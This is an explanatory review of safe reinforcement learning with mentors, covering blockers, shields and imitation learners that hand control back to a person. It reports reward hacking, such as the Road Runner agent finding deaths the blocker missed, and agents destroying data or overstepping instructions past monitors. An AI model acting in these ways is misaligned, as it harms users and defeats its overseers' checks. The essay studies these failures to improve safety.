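# Agents that avoid catastrophe by imitating a mentor, without a list of catastrophes

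## Why catastrophes cannot be listed in advance, and what a mentor adds

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software agents. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method depends on mistakes, because the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it and receiving a low reward. Mistakes are harmless when a program is learning a board game, but some can't be undone when it drives a car, operates on patients or looks after a company's servers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors catastrophes. The term includes events as small as a single car crash, because good driving afterwards does not undo it.

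Some proposals for avoiding catastrophes give the agent a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, whose actions the agent can watch or ask for. The case for a mentor starts from the observation in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) that designers cannot define the set of all bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment. If they could define it, they could program an agent to avoid those outcomes.

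### The missing list

Economists met the same difficulty long before computer scientists did. To get a worker to act well in every situation, an employer would ideally write a contract that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes such contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. People fail to think of some contingencies, decide that others are not worth the effort of drafting, and cannot describe others in terms a court could check.

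Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract of this kind. When OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, the agent learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output.

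A designer concerned only with safety could try to list catastrophes instead of specifying a complete reward function. That list is probably shorter than a list of everything people care about, but there are still three obstacles to writing it.

Some failures are new. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 safety tests for AI systems by the kind of risk they cover. 170 deal with risks developers already monitor, 33 with behaviour they anticipate but do not yet understand, and 5 with risks known from theory or documents but not currently identified in practice. Only 2 deal with entirely unforeseen behaviour, and even that is surprising, because it is hard to see how anyone could write a test for a failure nobody has thought of.

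Whether an action is harmful can also depend on everything that came before it. Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories, where a history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. The event happens at the step when the record, with the latest action added, falls into the set. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the set of life histories after which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. That action may be a single key press, and whether it belongs to the event depends on which window is open and what the agent typed a minute ago. Because the same key press is harmless in nearly every other history, a list of forbidden actions cannot specify the event.

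Some harms are easy to recognise but hard to define. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) audited AI agents working on computers and examined 65 actions that a language model judge had flagged as unsafe. The most common were file overwrites (19), data deletions (17) and database destructions (13). Three quarters of the 65 were irreversible, and in 97% of them the agent acknowledged no risk. A list of catastrophes could include destroying a database, but it could not simply ban overwriting files and deleting data, which are ordinary parts of such work. Almost none of the flagged actions was necessary for the task, so a rule against needless destruction would have caught them, but someone would have had to define "needless" for every task.

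People often recognise harm when they see it, so a natural remedy is to have a person veto bad actions, and perhaps to train a classifier on the vetoes. But Cohen and Hutter point out that an overseer may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never follow it herself because it is too intricate to follow by accident. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) explains that a mentor only has to know *a* safe action in the present situation, and need not recognise every catastrophic one. This is much easier, just as a competent driver can drive safely without a theory of the ways in which cars can crash.

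### Repeating what the mentor did

The simplest way to use a mentor is to record which actions she takes in which states and allow the agent only those. This rule relies on the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Cohen and Hutter grant that the rule may be adequate for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, just as a driver does not meet the same traffic in the same light on the same wet road again, so the rule almost never applies. Old observations may also stop holding if the world changes, for example if a river undermines a bridge that the mentor crossed safely last month.

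*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) shows a further weakness with a toy world in which repetition can cause the damage. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. She varies her choices from night to night because the clients like variety in particular proportions. One might want a Michelin-starred restaurant on one night in three, for example. Each client leaves for good if the recommendations so far become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of proportions as under the right one.

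Suppose an imitator sees the mentor send that client to a starred restaurant and then does the same every night. Each starred night is three times as likely under "always a star" as under "one night in three". After five such nights, the likelihood ratio is at least 3⁵ = 243, and the client has gone. The mentor might well have made any one of these recommendations, but the harm came from the sequence, which a rule about single states cannot detect.

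### Heaven or Hell

If the mentor's record runs out, the agent could try things for itself. Marcus Hutter showed how badly this can go in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He describes two possible worlds in which the agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines everything that follows. In one world, action 1 leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and action 0 leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. In the other world, the actions are reversed. An agent that knows which world it is in collects a total reward of *T* over *T* steps. An agent that doesn't know will get no reward in one of the two worlds, whichever action it picks.

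Choosing the first action at random does not help much. If the agent picks action 1 with probability *p*, its expected reward is *pT* in one world and (1 − *p*)*T* in the other, so in at least one of them it expects at most half of the available reward. Greater intelligence or computing power would not help, because the agent has nothing to learn from before its first action and no later choice can change the outcome.

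Hutter suggested a gentler standard, which compares each of the agent's choices with the best one available from its current position. The fatal first action then counts as one wrong decision rather than *T* lost rewards. He thought this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in hell then counts as a success, since all its actions there are equally good. Both have a point, but they are answering different questions. Hutter's standard evaluates the agent's judgement and does nothing to protect anyone who has to live in the world where the agent ends up.

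Ebtekar and Cohen cite an earlier proof that an agent guaranteed to learn optimal behaviour in a fully general environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. An agent held to the gentler standard can explore less, but it may never learn to behave optimally if it believes that exploring is not worthwhile.

Plaut and colleagues group theorists' ways around this problem into three types. The most common is to assume that every error is recoverable, either because someone resets the agent to its starting point from time to time or because every state remains reachable from every other. This assumption suits simulators. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving agent that gets a new car after each crash with one that has only one car, and most work that matters resembles the second case. Training in a simulator first is a partial answer, limited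 by how closely the simulator matches reality. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a salesperson's dealings with real clients, which no simulator comes close to reproducing.

A smaller body of work assumes that the agent has prior knowledge. In some of it, the agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe, which amounts to having the list that designers could not write. In other work, the agent knows one fully safe policy. This assumes less, but the results that Plaut and colleagues cite for this case also need periodic resets.

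The remaining option is to get help from a mentor. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can solve the problem by asking one question of a mentor who knows which action is which. But an agent that asks at every step saves nobody any work, so it needs a way to tell when it can act alone.

### Beliefs, queries and regret

A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each history. The agent and the mentor each have one, and the mentor's may be partly random, like the travel agent's. A *query* is a step at which the agent asks the mentor, who shows or takes the action. A *world-model* is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action.

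Many agents in this literature keep a set of world-models and weight them by Bayes' rule. A model's weight before the agent sees any data is its *prior*, and its weight afterwards is its *posterior*. For example, an agent in charge of a greenhouse might consider two models. The plants survive a cold night with the vent open with probability 0.9 under model A and 0.3 under model B. The agent gives each model a prior of 0.5. The mentor opens the vent one cold night and the plants survive. The agent multiplies each prior by the probability of survival under that model, getting 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, then rescales these weights to add up to 1. The posterior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If the plants survive a second such night, it becomes 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

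Model A can be split into two versions that agree about vents but disagree about the heating. In one, switching it off for an hour is harmless, and in the other it kills every plant. However many nights of open vents the agent observes, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, because both versions predicted those nights equally well. This is the Bayesian form of Heaven or Hell. Years of evidence about familiar actions can leave an untried one exactly as uncertain as before. The agent can at least notice that its surviving models disagree and take that as a reason to ask the mentor.

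Bayesian agents must assume *realizability*, meaning that the true world, or something close to it, is among their hypotheses, because a model that starts with weight zero keeps weight zero. They must also compute the posterior, which is infeasible for a large class of models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid both requirements by assuming *local generalization*. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as good in a similar one, and the loss is at most some constant times the distance between the two. The agent then asks for help when nothing in its experience is close enough to its current situation. The assumption is plausible on a gentle slope but much less so at the edge of a cliff, where a step forward that was safe in one spot can be catastrophic slightly further on.

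*Regret* is the gap between how well the mentor would have done and how well the agent did. Learning theorists usually require only that the average regret per step shrink to zero. An agent that blunders on 1,000 steps out of a million does well by that measure, even if one of those blunders is a crash. Small risks also accumulate. With a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, an agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole run come arbitrarily close to the mentor's.

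The last tool is a measure of how far one policy departs from another. The usual choice is the *KL divergence*. For two probability distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x* and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. The order of P and Q matters a great deal. Suppose the mentor takes an ordinary action with probability 0.999 and a drastic one with probability 0.001, while the agent takes each half the time. Then

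KL(agent‖mentor) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.76,

KL(mentor‖agent) = 0.999 ln(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.5) ≈ 0.69.

If the mentor never takes the drastic action, the upper figure becomes infinite and the lower one barely changes. A limit on KL(agent‖mentor) therefore heavily penalizes an agent for doing what the mentor would not do, whereas a limit on KL(mentor‖agent) mainly penalizes it for leaving out things the mentor does. But as Cohen and colleagues note, a Bayesian imitator that learns from the mentor's example can be relied on to make only KL(mentor‖imitator) small, which is the more lenient order.

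### Copying, asking and staying close

Some agents *copy* the mentor. They try to choose the actions the mentor would choose, so that events unfold roughly as they would with the mentor in charge. A perfect copy needs no reward function, so it has none to exploit, but it is also no better at the job than the mentor.

Other agents *ask when unsure*. They act alone in familiar situations and let the mentor choose in unfamiliar ones. Such an agent may also pursue its own reward, as Cohen and Hutter's does. Their agent plans for the worst world it still finds plausible, and defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better. An agent of this kind can come to outperform its mentor. Its queries take up the mentor's time, so much of the theory aims to show that they become rare.

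The third use, and the most widespread in practice, is to *stay close while pursuing reward*. Developers of language models such as ChatGPT first train a model to predict human text, then train it further for reward, with a KL penalty for straying from the original predictor. That predictor, called the *base policy*, stands in for the mentor, so the method is only as trustworthy as the base policy's resemblance to the mentor. An agent can also combine uses. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose copies the mentor when it is confident and queries the mentor otherwise.

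All of these approaches depend on the mentor being safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that where no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. Ebtekar and Cohen worry that a mentor who takes over inherits the results of whatever the agent has already done. A driver who has gone thirty years without an accident might still crash if she had to take the wheel halfway round a wet bend, at a speed she would never have chosen.

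## Learning to block catastrophes from human examples in Atari games

A designer who cannot list every catastrophe can ask a person to point them out as they come up, then train a program to take over that job. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. The method is still similar to using a list, because the program has to learn from examples what the list would have contained.

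The human's role in the scheme comes from *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava pits. Whenever it tries to step into one, the human cancels the move, leaves the agent where it stood and gives it a reward of −200 or worse. She only has to judge the situations the agent reaches, so she doesn't need to write rules for all the others. But she has to watch the whole time, and an agent may need 100 million frames to learn an Atari game, so Saunders and colleagues wanted to let her stop watching.

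### The blocker

They defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car learning to drive can be allowed to go too slowly, but not to hit a pedestrian. Nothing in an Atari game is that bad, so they chose one outcome in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not lose a life on the first level.

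For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have stepped in. The blocker oversaw the agent for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, the researchers set the blocker to stop any action that seemed even mildly suspicious, and relaxed it only as much as the agent needed to learn the game.

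Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but a run of ten million frames would still contain about a thousand deaths.

Saunders and colleagues also tested an agent that, after the human phase, was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, it never stopped causing them entirely, although each penalty was larger than anything it could earn in a whole game. Once the Pong agent learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, its new experience contained no penalties, and with further training it slowly forgot to stay away. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and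 0.3. A blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, however well the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

### A new way to die

Road Runner has a flaw that agents are known to find. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The agent could therefore earn more reward by dying, the outcome that the blocker had to prevent.

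An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker's examples presumably included nothing like this, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in their 20,000 training frames, then retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

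The incentive to die can't be the whole explanation, because in Pong the blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that the researchers had earlier rewarded for entering it. But Pong's forbidden zone is a strip along one edge of the screen, and there are few ways into it. Road Runner has many ways to die, and an agent that explores at random while collecting reward is in effect searching for the ones that the blocker has not learned to block.

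### The cost of labelling

The human's time is the seconds she needs per observation, times the number of observations she sees for each catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The ratio of frames to catastrophes was small at first because a beginner blunders often. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid the zone, and the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. They met a milder version of this problem in Space Invaders. After a few penalties for shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and never went near the others. Waiting for examples at the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers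 started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

Harder games would be worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and watching them would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the method would not scale even to other Atari games. It did save labour where it worked. In a shorter account of the experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) put the cost of supervising the whole Space Invaders run at 125 hours, against four hours of labelling. (At the labelling rate they give, 10,000 frames an hour, their 5 million frames would take 500.)

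### Catastrophes that someone can avert at the last moment

The researchers chose catastrophes they call *locally avoidable*, which an agent can prevent by changing course just beforehand. For example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past.

The method depends on this choice. When a catastrophe is locally avoidable, the overseer needs no skill at the game. She sees the danger on the screen and blocks the action, and the network learns from an image that shows the danger. When the catastrophe isn't locally avoidable, she has to spot the fatal action before anything looks wrong, because blocking later actions won't prevent it. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk on the same experiment, Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on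 a slippery road. He suggests that the human could block well before the danger point, which would also leave room for her own mistakes. That helps when she knows roughly where the point of no return is, as she probably does with the truck, but with an unfamiliar kind of failure she has no basis for choosing a margin.

### Recognising a catastrophe and not causing one

In an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders concluded that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Cohen and Hutter's objection that an overseer may miss a disastrous sequence of actions she would never follow herself. Saunders compares overseeing with finding the best action, but a mentor who acts for herself only needs to find a safe one.

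Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. On Monday it changes the key that encrypts the backups. On Thursday it deletes some old keys that no running program uses. The next week it wipes a faulty disk, planning to restore the data from a backup made before Monday, which nobody can now read because its key is gone. An experienced administrator reviewing each step could easily approve all three, yet she might go her whole career without taking all three herself. If she would take each step one time in a hundred, and the steps are independent, the probability that she takes all three is one in a million. An agent that finds reward at the end of this sequence will take it every time. The administrator's clean record is therefore poor evidence that she would stop the agent.

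Abel and colleagues prove a guarantee for a human who blocks an agent's actions. Suppose her estimate of every action's long-run value is within β of the truth. If she blocks every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking one, she never blocks the best action, and every action she allows is at most 4β worse than it. But her estimate has to be that close for *every* action. If she thinks that wiping the disk is harmless when it would ruin the company, β is as large as the loss from that ruin, and the guarantee is too loose to rule it out.

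She could fall back on blocking anything that she would not have done herself. This would answer the objection, but the agent would then be imitating her, and there would be little need for a theory of catastrophes.

Recent studies of people overseeing software agents suggest that the worry is practical. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The participants failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Faulty code is not a catastrophe, but overseers who miss a fault and still feel confident won't know when to call for help.

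Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers received a request to approve a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since the danger was obvious, these testers probably failed through inattention, so the result is only indirectly relevant to Cohen and Hutter's point about intricate sequences. It is more relevant to the 2017 method, because a blocker trained on these testers' decisions would have learned to approve nearly everything.

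### Shields learned from the agent's own mistakes

An agent can also collect the examples itself. A *shield* is a rule that bars particular actions in particular states, and it originally had to be built from a written safety requirement. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) instead had an agent keep a table of each action that had proved catastrophic and the state it was taken in, and barred the agent from repeating that action in that state.

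The test used a grid where some squares occasionally turn to lava. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping in lava lost 1,000. The agent with the table never made the same mistake twice, and was the only one that reliably settled on the best route. Several other agents learned to avoid lava by hardly moving. Ten agents sharing one table found the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

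Some agent has to make each mistake once before it goes in the table, whereas the human in the 2017 scheme could prevent even the first. A table also doesn't generalise, so an agent that falls into lava on one square doesn't learn to avoid lava on the next. This may be tolerable for a fleet of cars, where all the others can learn from one crash, but a table can't help if the first catastrophe leaves nobody to use it.

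Shperberg and colleagues also assume that the agent learns immediately which action caused the catastrophe. To show why this is a strong assumption, they describe a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake was entering the chain, so an agent that records only the last action will block the wrong one. They suggest that experts could identify the true cause afterwards, as investigators do with plane crashes.

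Newer shields rely less on learning from harmful mistakes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a learned model of the environment and rules out any policy that could end badly in the worst case the model allows. Under its assumptions, this gives a high-confidence guarantee of safety even while the agent is learning. In most test environments, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) led to about as many violations as an ideal shield. But it treated every action as unsafe at first, and the experiments suggested a need to explore states that the shield would not allow. Using a mentor is meant to settle who explores those states and at what risk.

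### Blockers in 2026

The closest successors to the 2017 blocker are in robotics. The system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) learns to predict, one step ahead, whether a human will take over from a robot. *UniIntervene* (2026) goes further by having a learned model do much of the intervening. In its experiments, the main problem in training was slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure, so they are a weak test of whether such a model prevents catastrophes.

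Blockers for software agents are now ordinary products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one on by default for most paying users. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command and applies more than twenty written rules, covering things such as mass deletion and disabling logs. This largely removes the labour problem of 2017, since nobody had to label 20,000 frames for each new task, but it uses a list again, which the language model interprets.

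This blocker stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, far more than the testers did. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A miss rate of this size is much lower than an inattentive human's, but still far too high to prevent every catastrophe. If a blocker has an independent 89% chance of catching each dangerous action, it has about a 10% chance of catching twenty in a row.

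In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also made timing an explicit target. They trained a blocker on recorded runs in which a language model had labeled local avoidability by marking the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. The version of their blocker that missed fewer cases failed to step in by that point in 21.7% of unsafe runs and interrupted about a quarter of safe ones. The best general-purpose model they tested missed 18% of unsafe runs. Two other blockers missed under 10% but interrupted well over half of the safe runs.

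Interruptions can themselves lower an agent's success rate. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), an agent answering questions succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, and 51% or 54% of the time when a learned critic interrupted it, depending on the critic's threshold. Random interruptions at the same rate lowered success by a similar amount, which suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the drop.

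None of this resolves Cohen and Hutter's objection. *DreamGuard* (2026) addresses part of it by predicting where a run is heading, since steps that each look harmless can together lead to harm. But a blocker of this kind must still recognise the hazard it predicts. *SEAM* (2026) tested how well agents that operate a computer notice harm when the evidence is spread over several screens. Asked directly whether to go ahead with a harmful task, they answered "stop" in 29–45% of cases when the fact that revealed the harm was in the record they were viewing, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email some screens earlier. Even when agents recognised the harm, they often went ahead and caused it.

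## Driving and robot imitators that hand control back

A blocker has to judge actions that an agent chose in pursuit of reward. If the agent instead copied the mentor perfectly, there would be nothing to block. The simplest way to make a copy is *behaviour cloning*, which means recording what the mentor saw and did, then training a program to predict her actions from her observations. Researchers have taught neural networks to steer cars this way since the late 1980s.

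A clone can predict the mentor's actions very well and still drive badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained one on a person's laps in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. A similar problem arose in Super Mario Bros., where the mentor was a planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some way off, so the clone never learned what to do when it was right up against one, and often got stuck there.

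### How one slip becomes many

Suppose the mentor always takes the same action in the same state, and the imitator picks a different action a fraction ε of the time on states from the mentor's runs. A run lasts *T* steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1.

Until the imitator makes its first mistake, it visits the same states the mentor would, so its error rate ε on the mentor's states still applies. Its chance of making at least one mistake in *T* steps is therefore at most *T*ε. After a mistake, it may reach a state that its training did not cover, because the mentor never visited it, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. At most *T* steps remain, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε.

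With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the chance of a slip is at most 0.1 and the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. The bound on extra cost is vacuous once *T*ε reaches 1. With the same ε and *T* = 1,000, for example, the bound is 1,000, which is the most a run of that length can cost.

Real errors can grow almost this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last prediction. If there are only two possible items, one slip can make every later prediction wrong until another slip reverses it. For ε = 0.001, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000, which is about sixty times as many mistakes in a run ten times as long.

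### Labelling the imitator's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. An ordinary clone drives first, and for every state it reaches, the mentor supplies the action she would have taken. The program adds these examples to its data, retrains, and drives again. If the clone keeps drifting towards the edge of the track, the next round of data will include many examples of what the mentor would do there. On the floating track, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

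To see why this helps, suppose the imitator has error rate ε on the states it reaches itself, and that a single wrong action, after which the mentor takes over for the rest of the run, adds at most *u* to the total cost compared with the right action. If we start with a run driven entirely by the mentor and give the imitator one more step at a time, each step adds at most *u*ε on average, so *T* steps add at most *uT*ε. With *u* = 5, ε = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 1,000 under the earlier bound.

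DAgger's bound requires that some policy the program can learn copies the mentor well on all the accumulated states, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. More importantly, *u* must be small, meaning that the mentor could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. If one action can ruin the rest of the run, as in a catastrophe, *u* is as large as *T* and the bound goes back to *T*²ε, so DAgger's improvement disappears where it would matter most.

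Training is also dangerous, because an imitator learns to recover from dangerous situations by getting into them. The kart fell off the track many times before it learned to stay on, and the game put it back each time.

### Deciding when to hand over

DAgger is also hard on a human mentor. For every frame, she has to say how she would steer a car that is mostly following someone else's steering, and people steer well only when they can feel the result. Later systems therefore give her real control of the car some of the time, which raises the question of who decides when.

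Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a second neural network to determine when the mentor should drive. Their system, SafeDAgger, drove in a racing simulator. The mentor was a hand-written controller that received the position of every nearby car, while the imitator received only a camera image. The second network learned to predict whether the imitator's steering would differ from the mentor's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. Whenever it predicted a larger difference, the mentor drove.

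A plain clone drove poorly alone. With this arrangement it completed its test laps perfectly, and the mentor drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. Zhang and Cho then retrained the imitator on the frames the second network flagged. After three rounds it drove perfectly without help, though it was tested for at most three laps on each of three tracks.

Any fixed limit on steering error will be too strict in some places or too loose in others, because an error that is harmless on an open road may be fatal beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a measure of doubt. They trained ten networks on the same task and let the imitator act only when the ten roughly agreed and their average action was close to the mentor's. The idea is that a sensible mentor avoids danger, so an unfamiliar state is probably nearer to danger than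 a familiar one.

This works for walls, but some jobs require the mentor to go close to danger every time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving a fork towards someone's mouth. Every demonstration includes that moment, so the networks will probably agree on what to do then, even though there is almost no room for error. Networks trained on the same data may also agree in an unfamiliar state because they all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

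#### A person takes the wheel

In *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, the human decides who drives. She watches the imitator drive, takes over when she thinks it is in trouble, steers back to safety and then returns control. The imitator learns only from the stretches when she is driving. The system also records how much an ensemble of networks disagreed at each takeover, and averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold for doubt.

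The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the trained imitator in awkward positions within 8 metres of the parked cars. It had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre from positions where its doubt was below the threshold, compared with 7.5 from positions above it. The threshold clearly separated bad situations from better ones, but the imitator still drove terribly from the positions marked as safe, hitting something about every 1.6 kilometres.

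Kelly and colleagues also tested the method on a real car, with a safety driver on board and parked cars that existed only in software. Over the first 5,000 samples, the plain clone had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. They warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions. They add that the method is unsuitable wherever a person cannot quickly spot danger and react, so it cannot be used against the slow, intricate disasters that Cohen and Hutter worry about. The finished policy drove alone in these tests, and they left it to future work to use the threshold to hand back control.

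#### A budget for help

In ThriftyDAgger, the robot again decides when to ask for help. It asks when an ensemble disagrees about the current state, or when a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task is low. The second test is meant to catch familiar but delicate moments such as the one with the fork. The supervisor sets a budget, for example 1% of steps, and the program sets its thresholds to match.

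One simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, starting from 30 human demonstrations. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and a plain clone given extra demonstrations. Removing either of ThriftyDAgger's two tests lowered its successes to 49. The full version succeeded in all 20 attempts when it could also call for help after training.

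Hoque and colleagues then had a real surgical robot route a cable around four pegs, guided only by a small camera image. The clone failed all 15 attempts. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 on its own and in all 15 with help. In a study where ten people each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best system.

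These are good results for saving a supervisor's time, but a budget for help requests is an odd way to manage danger. The robot asks for help in roughly the riskiest 1% of the states it has visited, whether it is folding towels or handling acid. If 5% of the states are dangerous, it will begin acting in most of them without help.

Handing over control can also cause new problems, because it can put the imitator in situations that neither it nor the mentor would have reached alone. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) studied a driving imitator with a final layer that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. An action counts as safe if some fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, would still avoid a collision whatever the other drivers did. If engineers add this layer only after training, the imitator's error can again grow with the square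 of the length of the run. If they include it during training, the error grows linearly, because the imitator learns to cope with having its actions replaced. The method needs a written definition of a collision, which is easy to provide for cars, but anything more complicated would again require a list of catastrophes.

### When the quadratic cost is real

For more than a decade, the *T*² bound was the standard argument for asking the mentor questions during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound is often too pessimistic. They accept that one mistake can ruin the rest of a run, but improve the estimate of how often mistakes happen.

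In the older analysis, *n* recorded runs reduce the error rate *per step* to roughly 1/*n*, however long the runs are. Foster and colleagues train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which adds up the logarithm of 1/*p* over all the steps in a run, where *p* is the probability the clone gave to the mentor's action at that step. They prove that this reduces the chance of *any* slip in a run to roughly 1/*n*. Longer runs contain more evidence about the mentor, which makes up for the extra opportunities to go wrong.

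Suppose the mentor's policy is one of *N* candidates, the total reward in a run is at most *R*, and the clone learns from *n* recorded runs. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most 8*R* ln(2*N*/δ)/*n*. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, that is about 1.5% of *R*, regardless of the number of steps in a run.

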